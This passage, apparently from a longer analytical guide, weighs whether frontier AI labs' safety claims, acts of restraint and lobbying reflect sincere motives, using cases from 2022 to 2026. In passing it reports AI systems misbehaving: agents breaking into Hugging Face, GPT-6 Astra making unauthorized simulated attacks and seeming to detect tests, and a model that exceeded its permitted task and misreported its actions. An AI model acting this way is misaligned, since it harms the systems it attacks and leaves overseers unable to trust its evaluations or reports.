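The labs also argue that someone will build these systems anyway, so the world is better off with a careful developer among the leaders. As a made-up example, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% if only careless companies compete. If a careful lab joins them, with a 40% chance of building the dangerous system first and a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk falls to 24%.

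Developing leading AI models also brings influence. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both spoke when the UN Security Council discussed recent AI incidents in September 2026. Seven months earlier, the military was already using Claude and wanted to keep using it, so Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms, which a charity with the same views could not have done.

### Why critics want people to leave

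Critics reply that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. In the example, the careful lab does more harm than good if its presence raises every company's risk by more than a quarter. If the increase is a third, to 20% for the careful lab and 40% for the others, the overall risk is 32%, which is higher than if the lab had never existed. Nobody has measured how much such a lab actually raises the risk, so admirers and critics can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether the lab does more good than harm.

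Some of the people who know the labs best side with the critics. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would do it too much harm. He thought Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Critics would expect this too, although a lab that was only keeping up with faster rivals might look the same.

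A reputation for safety can also attract people to capability work who would otherwise refuse to do it. In Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, says he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. Such researchers also make the work more respectable. A legislator who sees people known for worrying about AI build advanced systems may conclude that the technology can't be very dangerous.

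On October 8, Yoshua Bengio made the most prominent appeal, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He told researchers that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States has to beat China, and each company's belief that it has to beat its rivals. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time. He conceded that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, but he warned them about motivated reasoning. He said it had once let him continue work he loved by telling himself that others would fix any dangers.

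Whether leaving a lab helps depends on the job. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the lab loses capability work, but when someone who tests models before release leaves, it may lose the person who would have objected to a bad one. If the staff who cared most about safety had all left OpenAI in August, the company might well have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Bengio could reply that a lab that lost them would also lose its claim to be careful, making regulation more likely. Benton's choice avoids part of the problem because he was about to join METR, some of whose staff now work inside Anthropic.

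Bengio has a stake in this too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it and similar groups lacked "people like you". That doesn't make his argument wrong, but a researcher should ask whether leaving would still be a good idea if LawZero were not hiring.

### When safety work makes models stronger

Nonprofits that sell no AI can also speed up its development. A benchmark gives developers a target, and if a computer can grade the answers, a company can use similar problems to train its models. OpenAI paid for the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, which doesn't build models. Training methods can have larger effects. In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, presented an early form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare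 a system's outputs and training favors the kind they prefer. The method was meant to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, but it also helped OpenAI turn a program that predicts text into ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano argued that it had sped up AI only a little, because other methods would have worked nearly as well.

Safetywashing means presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities. On many benchmarks, the scores closely tracked both general ability and the computing power used in training. A lab could therefore train a bigger model without doing any safety research and announce that the new model was safer.

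Suppose a lab's new model scores 75 on a test of truthfulness, up from 60. If other companies' models of similar ability also score about 75, the lab's safety team deserves no credit for the increase. If they score about 65, then 10 of the 15 points may come from something the lab did for safety. Users benefit from the increase in both cases, but it isn't evidence that the lab gave up anything for safety, because the lab would have wanted a more capable model anyway. The researchers proposed counting work as safety research only if they could separate its results from general progress in capability.

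Since then, some tests have begun to show the opposite pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). A lab can't do well on a test like this just by making its model more capable. But the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. This makes another form of safetywashing possible, because a stronger model might score better by detecting the test and behaving well until it ends.

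A safety nonprofit can't completely avoid contributing to capability, but it can say in advance what it expects its work to contribute. It could ask whether a lab's capability team would pay for the work. If so, it should explain why the safety benefit is worth it, and it could publish the results while keeping the test problems private. LawZero will face this question too, since companies would want any of its designs that worked.

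### How to judge an act of restraint

Labs do sometimes hold back, and four questions help to judge what an act of restraint reveals about their motives:

- What did it cost?
- Who can verify the cost?
- Did the lab announce the rule before it was tempted to break it?
- Which selfish motive would explain the act equally well?

How strongly a lab's restraint suggests good motives depends on what the lab expected to lose when it decided, minus what it expected to gain. A lab that turns down a $100 million contract and expects the publicity to bring in $80 million expects to lose only $20 million overall. If the contract later turns out to have been worth ten times as much, the lab lost more than it expected, but its decision is no better evidence of good motives.

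Verification is often the weakest part of a claim of restraint. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders have only the company's word for the amount, although an auditor could check it against canceled accounts and rejected orders. Amodei could also cite the policy in an argument with American officials, so the lost revenue may have been partly an investment.

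A rule is more convincing when a lab announces it in advance, because the lab can't then shape it to fit what it already wanted to do. It also matters whether the lab had selfish reasons to act, since an act is weak evidence of sincerity if insincere labs would have done the same. For instance, a lab short of computing power might delay a model for that reason alone, so the delay reveals little about its motives.

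### Two models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed.

By delaying, Anthropic may have lost the chance to own the best-known product in the industry. But hardly anyone in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular, so Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less. The public also learned of the decision only afterward. A skeptic would say that a young company had an unfinished product and too few staff and chips to serve the public, and later described this as restraint. Board minutes or messages to investors from 2022 could settle the matter. If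 they show that the product was ready to launch and that executives held it back because they feared starting a race, it is much more likely that the restraint was sincere.

The 2022 decision also had a built-in limit, because a lab that waits until its rivals have caught up avoids starting a race but will still join one that someone else starts.

In a more recent case, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The restriction therefore went beyond what Anthropic had promised, but it also followed no rule that outsiders could have checked beforehand.

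The skeptical explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone and that a model too dangerous to sell made excellent advertising. The company also kept using the model itself, so the restriction didn't slow its own research. Its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 fits both explanations. They share an underlying model, but the public gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. That could be a careful way to release a dangerous model or an ordinary premium tier. An evaluator with inside access could check how much spare computing capacity Anthropic had in April. The organizations that received the model could report how many serious flaws it found that they hadn't known about.

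### OpenAI's canceled model

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

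The cancellation hurt OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer event, and Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He also pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which counts against the idea that OpenAI canceled the launch to excite investors.

But OpenAI gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it might seem. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power loses less by postponing a model that would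 attract even more use. OpenAI also kept the same base model for future versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, November 2026, *AI #195*), so the sacrifice was closer to a delay of several weeks than to the loss of a model.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding OpenAI's passing score was. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra when the AI Security Institute published its findings on the model's simulated attacks. The company could remove much of the doubt by publishing all three models' scores on the two tests, along with the passing score and the date it was set. The cancellation was what OpenAI said it was if GPT-6.2 passed the same tests with the same passing score, but it was mostly a postponement if OpenAI lowered that score in between. The evaluators OpenAI has since given access could check this without revealing how the tests work.

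OpenAI had also paused some development that summer. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped certain training for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it improved its security. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28, after setting stricter requirements. Pausing training answers the charge that labs speed up the race more directly than canceling a release, which doesn't pause development. But any company might stop work for two weeks after its software had broken into someone else's systems, if only to avoid another lawsuit or a new law.

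### Moonshot's filtered training data

The Chinese lab Moonshot reported an unusually precise figure for how much capability it gave up to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, and still released a model far better at hacking than the previous one.

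Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, so anyone can check the 81%. The 90.5% is harder to check because it describes what the model could do without the filtering. The selfish explanation is fairly strong. Most customers don't pay for hacking ability, and a company that publishes its weights can't take them back after a disaster, so it has good reason to avoid blame in advance. Moonshot's scores on ordinary programming would help separate the two explanations. If the filtering also made the model worse at work that customers pay for, the company gave up something valuable. Evaluators could also measure how easily someone can retrain the model to hack. If it takes an afternoon, the filtering does little to protect the public, whatever Moonshot's motives were.

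### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint was limiting how the American military could use Claude. The company already supplied the military and says it was the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks. Its contracts ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The chronology below draws mainly on court records described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

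| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refused |
| February 27 | Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designated Claude a "supply chain risk" |
| March 6 | The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
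| March 26 | A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the penalties |
| April 8 | A federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law |
| August 27 | Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful |
| September 25 | The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

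Anthropic won one case and lost the other, and the Pentagon's ban remained in force. Fortune (2026) reported that Lin found officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. The appeals court applied a broader law, passed in 2018, and held that the government did not have to show that Anthropic had bad intent. The majority wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," though it saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

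The size of the loss is hard to establish, partly because Anthropic described it differently to different audiences. On March 5, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. Days later, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Both statements may be true, since Rao was counting customers who might leave out of caution. But Anthropic had an incentive to reassure its customers and to show the court that it had been harmed, so neither statement should settle the matter. Its audited accounts will eventually give a better idea of the loss.

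The dispute also brought in customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after Anthropic lost the contract, Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people a day signed up the following week. Some of them were angry that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

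A skeptic can therefore describe the refusal as good marketing. The limits were also narrow. Amodei supported AI for foreign intelligence and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense once they were reliable. His claim that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation is in some doubt, because media reports that the company itself submitted to the court said Anthropic had raised concerns with a contractor, Palantir, about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

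The order of events counts against the marketing explanation. The limits were already in Anthropic's contracts when Hegseth demanded their removal. Before Amodei refused, the government had threatened to blacklist the company and to use emergency powers to force the safeguards out. The day after his refusal, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* quoted a warning that enforcing this in full would be "a death blow". The formal designation was much narrower, but Anthropic couldn't have known that when it refused. Few companies would take such a risk for a surge in downloads that nobody had predicted.

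This makes the refusal the best evidence among these cases that Anthropic will accept losses to keep to a limit it has set. It is much weaker evidence that the company would slow its own research, because the dispute was about how a customer could use Claude, and a lab could sincerely oppose mass surveillance while still racing its rivals to superintelligence.

The refusal also worried people who didn't question Anthropic's motives. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that a supplier able to change its model's behavior might make the software stop working during an operation. On this view, a private company's restraint can be a problem in itself, because voters didn't choose its limits. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. If she is right, the penalties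 have made restraint riskier for every other lab, so a rival that accepts the terms may be no less sincere than Anthropic but less able to bear the consequences of refusing.

The outcome of the dispute should help distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic was still fighting in October, long after the surge in downloads, and it told investors that the conflict could significantly harm its reputation however the courts ruled. If it settles and publishes a contract that keeps both limits, it will have held to them after the publicity stopped benefiting it. If it settles on secret terms, outsiders should assume that at least one limit has become weaker.

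## Lobbying for rules that may also help the lobbyist

Labs that limit their own conduct often ask governments to impose similar limits on everyone. The motives behind these requests are hard to judge because the same rule can protect the public and hurt the lobbyist's competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. An AI company that asks for regulation can have both moral and commercial motives, and its leaders may not know which is stronger.

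### How a safety rule can protect a large company

*Regulatory capture* occurs when rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) expressed the usual suspicion that the leading AI labs may want rules to "cement their market position and block new competitors."

Rules that impose fixed costs can help a large developer by hurting its smaller competitors more. Suppose every AI developer must pay for a $5 million audit each year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on the audit, while one with $50 million spends 10%. If the small developer was making a yearly profit of $4 million, it now loses $1 million a year and closes. If the large developer then picks up $20 million of those sales and keeps half as profit, it gains $10 million, twice what it pays for the audit. It would therefore profit from the law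 even if auditors never found a dangerous model.

An exemption for small developers changes this. If the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the audit costs each of them at most 1% of revenue. The small developer survives, and the large one pays $5 million without gaining a competitive advantage, so its support for the law is better evidence of good motives. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use this threshold, and Amodei has cited them as laws that shield smaller labs. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. Their customers might, for example, demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

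Regulatory capture depends on a rule's effects, so it can happen even if everyone who lobbied for the rule was sincere. A greedy company can also lobby for a rule that saves lives. Legislators should judge the rule on what it would do, and treat a company's support mainly as evidence about the company.

### How to judge a policy position

An outsider can test any advocate's position in five steps:

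1. Work out whom the rule binds, and whether it exempts the advocate.
2. Estimate who pays, including companies that would lose customers or fall behind.
3. Check whether the advocate already follows the rule voluntarily.
4. Look for other rules that the advocate supports even though they would hurt it.
5. Compare what the advocate asks for in private with what it says in public. Draft bills, proposed amendments and political donations are the best evidence.

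A sincere lab may support a rule that it would not follow alone. Suppose a two-month delay costs a lab $3 billion if its rivals keep going, but only $500 million if they all delay too. If one lab's delay does little for safety while a general delay does a lot, the lab has good reason to support a law requiring the delay but not to delay alone. An insincere lab would behave the same way, so outsiders learn little from a lab's refusal to go first. They learn more if the lab refuses even an inexpensive first step.

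### Amodei's proposals to slow AI development

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for embedded evaluators. It also called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Nobody could say exactly what governing the pace would involve. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warned that while the idea stayed vague, opponents would misrepresent what its supporters wanted, and supporters would promise benefits that might never come.

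Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, was more specific. It proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. The government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

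The law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but it is hard to say which lab would lose the most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If all labs slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. But a lab that gets more help from its own models loses more by waiting to use them, and METR's estimates suggest that Anthropic gets a lot. A waiting period that applied only to models better than any rival's would mostly affect the leader. The rule could therefore help or hurt Anthropic commercially, depending on how Congress wrote it.

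Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It had already allowed embedded evaluators, and it then promised not to use each new frontier model to research improvements to later models for the first 14 days after training. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14-day wait, which Anthropic calls an experiment, is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require.

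Two analyses used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that predicts how AI will develop, to estimate how long these steps would delay advances in AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, looked at when AI could fully automate AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at when superintelligence would arrive.

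| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at two or three days, which he thought was slightly too low. These forecasts are speculative, and the figures for the waiting periods assume that they stay in force for as long as progress is rapid. But Amodei had argued in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and by these estimates even his proposed law would add only a few months.

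In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the proposals to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Investors didn't seem to expect much sacrifice either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the price should have fallen if investors expected the promise to be expensive.

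The 14-day wait is still more useful to outsiders than another essay, because they can check it. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, but METR staff in Anthropic's offices could confirm when the company started using each one for research. If Anthropic extends the wait to 60 days before any law requires it, that will be much better evidence of its motives.

Amodei also supports some rules that could hurt his company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite on both points. Six weeks earlier, a draft bill from Anthropic had asked for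 the opposite on state laws.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) drew wider attention on October 16 to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company publicly said state AI rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. Amodei wrote then that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI."

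Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Critics thought the requirements it offered in return were weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's let evaluators certify themselves and never allowed the government to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Much the same incentive led auditors in Gujarat to pass polluting factories.

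The draft also made it hard to stop a dangerous model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from releasing it. Hashim still thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

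Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended most of the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published framework as bill text, that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include, and that the risk threshold came from California law. He added that some members of Congress would not support any bill that left the states unconstrained, but he promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates a draft to show what it is asking for, so Anthropic must have been roughly content with weak terms.

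On December 7, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This makes it less likely that he deliberately said one thing in public and another in private. But it also means his essays are a poor guide to what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for, and a bill depends on the lobbyists' text. Anthropic did badly on the fifth step of the test in October, and the November essay only partly makes up for this, because it is another public statement.

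Anthropic could fix the problem by publishing any bill text on the day it gives the text to a legislator. A company that asks for the same things in public and in private would lose little except some room to negotiate.

### Sacks's charge and the antitrust suit

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and was formerly his AI czar, has made the capture charge most prominently. In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026), and he wanted them to do it without asking for anything in return. He also thought that product liability, rather than government approval of models, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI,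 *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier*, 2026).

Sacks is right that Anthropic needs nobody's permission to wait 60 days instead of 14. His argument is weaker against a general slowdown, which no lab can bring about alone. Liability also can't replace prevention when the damage could exceed what a company is worth. If an AI catastrophe cost $14 trillion, a company worth $1.4 trillion could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of lawsuits wouldn't make it as careful as the public would want.

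The same test applies to Sacks. In November 2025, the New York Times counted 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments, in a story he disputed. Light regulation would probably help many of them. His conflict of interest is at least as relevant as Amodei's, though it doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic.

Some critics who favor regulation share part of his worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argued that AI needs rules but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design them. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass an AI bill, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Labs that expect regulation anyway have a selfish reason to help shape it, whatever their other motives.

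Labs that try to slow down together without a law also risk antitrust claims. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

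The subscribers have a reasonable concern, because companies that agree to delay better products can hurt customers, just as companies that agree to raise prices can. But the subscribers have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not prove that. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. This partly answers Sacks's question, since labs can usually lobby for a slowdown legally, even though privately agreeing to one could break the law.

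An antitrust waiver would also be valuable to a cartel. Most of the experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If the government granted a waiver, it could limit the labs' talks to safety, send an official to each meeting and publish the minutes. A lab that objected to those conditions would give outsiders a reason to doubt its stated motive for wanting the talks.

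### Two California bills

Two California bills gave AI companies specific rules to support or oppose. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

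| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and argued for federal rules instead | Did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European agreements |
| Google and Meta | Opposed it | Did not endorse it before it passed; technology trade groups lobbied against it |

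Anthropic first asked California legislators to drop the new agency proposed in SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei told Newsom in a letter that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The letter added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning (Anthropic, 2024). Admirers can argue that Anthropic helped a bill its main competitors were trying to kill, while critics can reply that it first weakened the bill, in part by seeking limits on the state's power to act before a disaster, which matters most if the disaster can't be undone.

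Anthropic gave up much less by supporting SB 53. In its endorsement, Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." When a company's own practices become law, its rivals may have to pay to catch up while it changes almost nothing. But OpenAI also already published a safety framework and did not endorse the bill, so Anthropic's endorsement is some evidence that the two companies had different attitudes to regulation.

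Elon Musk publicly supported SB 1047 even though it would have bound his own AI company, xAI. This counts in his favor under the fourth step of the test, but less than it otherwise would, because the bill would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because AI safety rules should be federal. That position is reasonable, and outsiders can test it by seeing whether the company supports a strong federal bill. AIAIAI.FYI reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's leaders now think labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Endorsing a particular bill, with its enforcement provisions intact, would be more convincing.

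### Political money on both sides

Companies and their executives also try to influence regulation through elections. Leading the Future is a *super PAC*, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors one national policy over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

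Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards. Meta had committed about $65 million to its own political groups by then. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so the final totals are almost certainly higher.

Filings with the Federal Election Commission reveal only part of this spending. Super PACs have to name their donors in these filings, which show, for example, that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. But nonprofits like Public First Action generally don't have to name their donors, and outsiders know about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm. Each side could make its motives easier to judge by publishing a full list of donors to all its groups.

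Leading the Future's backers say that a patchwork of state laws would hurt startups. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many startups, so it could sincerely believe this and also profit from preventing such laws. But the RAISE Act exempts smaller developers, so concern for startups doesn't fully explain the group's campaign against the act's sponsor. Anthropic's donation supports candidates who would regulate Anthropic too, which makes its stated motives more credible. But the donation also helps elect people who may listen when Anthropic's lobbyists propose a bill.

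Employees' donations can reveal disagreements that don't appear in official statements. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, against the wishes of OpenAI's president, Brockman. Anthropic's employees donated in line with their executives. The OpenAI donations are better evidence of sincere belief, because those employees went against their president to support a candidate who wanted to regulate their employer. Anthropic's employees may be just as sincere, but loyalty to the company would also explain their donations. In both cases, the largest donors may not be typical of the staff.

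### Nonprofits that lobby

Nonprofit leaders can also profit from the rules their organizations support. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. In July 2024, critics pointed out that the bill's safety requirements could bring customers to Gray Swan. Hendrycks announced he would give up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

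Giving up the shares was a good answer to the charge that he supported the bill for money. It would have been more convincing if he had done it before anyone complained, since he must have known about the conflict when his group started lobbying. It also showed only that he wanted the bill to pass more than he wanted the shares, not that the bill was good. His challenge to the venture capitalists was less fair than it sounds, because selling their AI investments would mean giving up much of their business. But legislators had reason to discount what those investors said about the bill's costs.

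In 2025, OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk to demand information from its nonprofit critics. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents. They included Encode, a group that supported SB 53, and the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticizes AI companies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home during dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators and former employees. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding the company's critics.

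Outsiders should ask any advocate Kwon's question about funding. But a demand for messages with legislators about a bill goes well beyond asking whether Musk had paid for the criticism, and a small nonprofit may struggle to afford a lawyer to respond. OpenAI could instead have asked each group for a list of donations from Musk and his companies. The nonprofits could make such demands harder to justify by publishing their large donations, as Epoch AI does.

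The Midas Project's September 2026 analysis of attacks on safety advocates acknowledged that the safety side has funders too. The same month, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argued instead that labs, evaluators, donors and subsidized journalists form a network that spreads fear to gain power over AI. Some of the ties it describes are real, and they make agreement among these groups weaker evidence.

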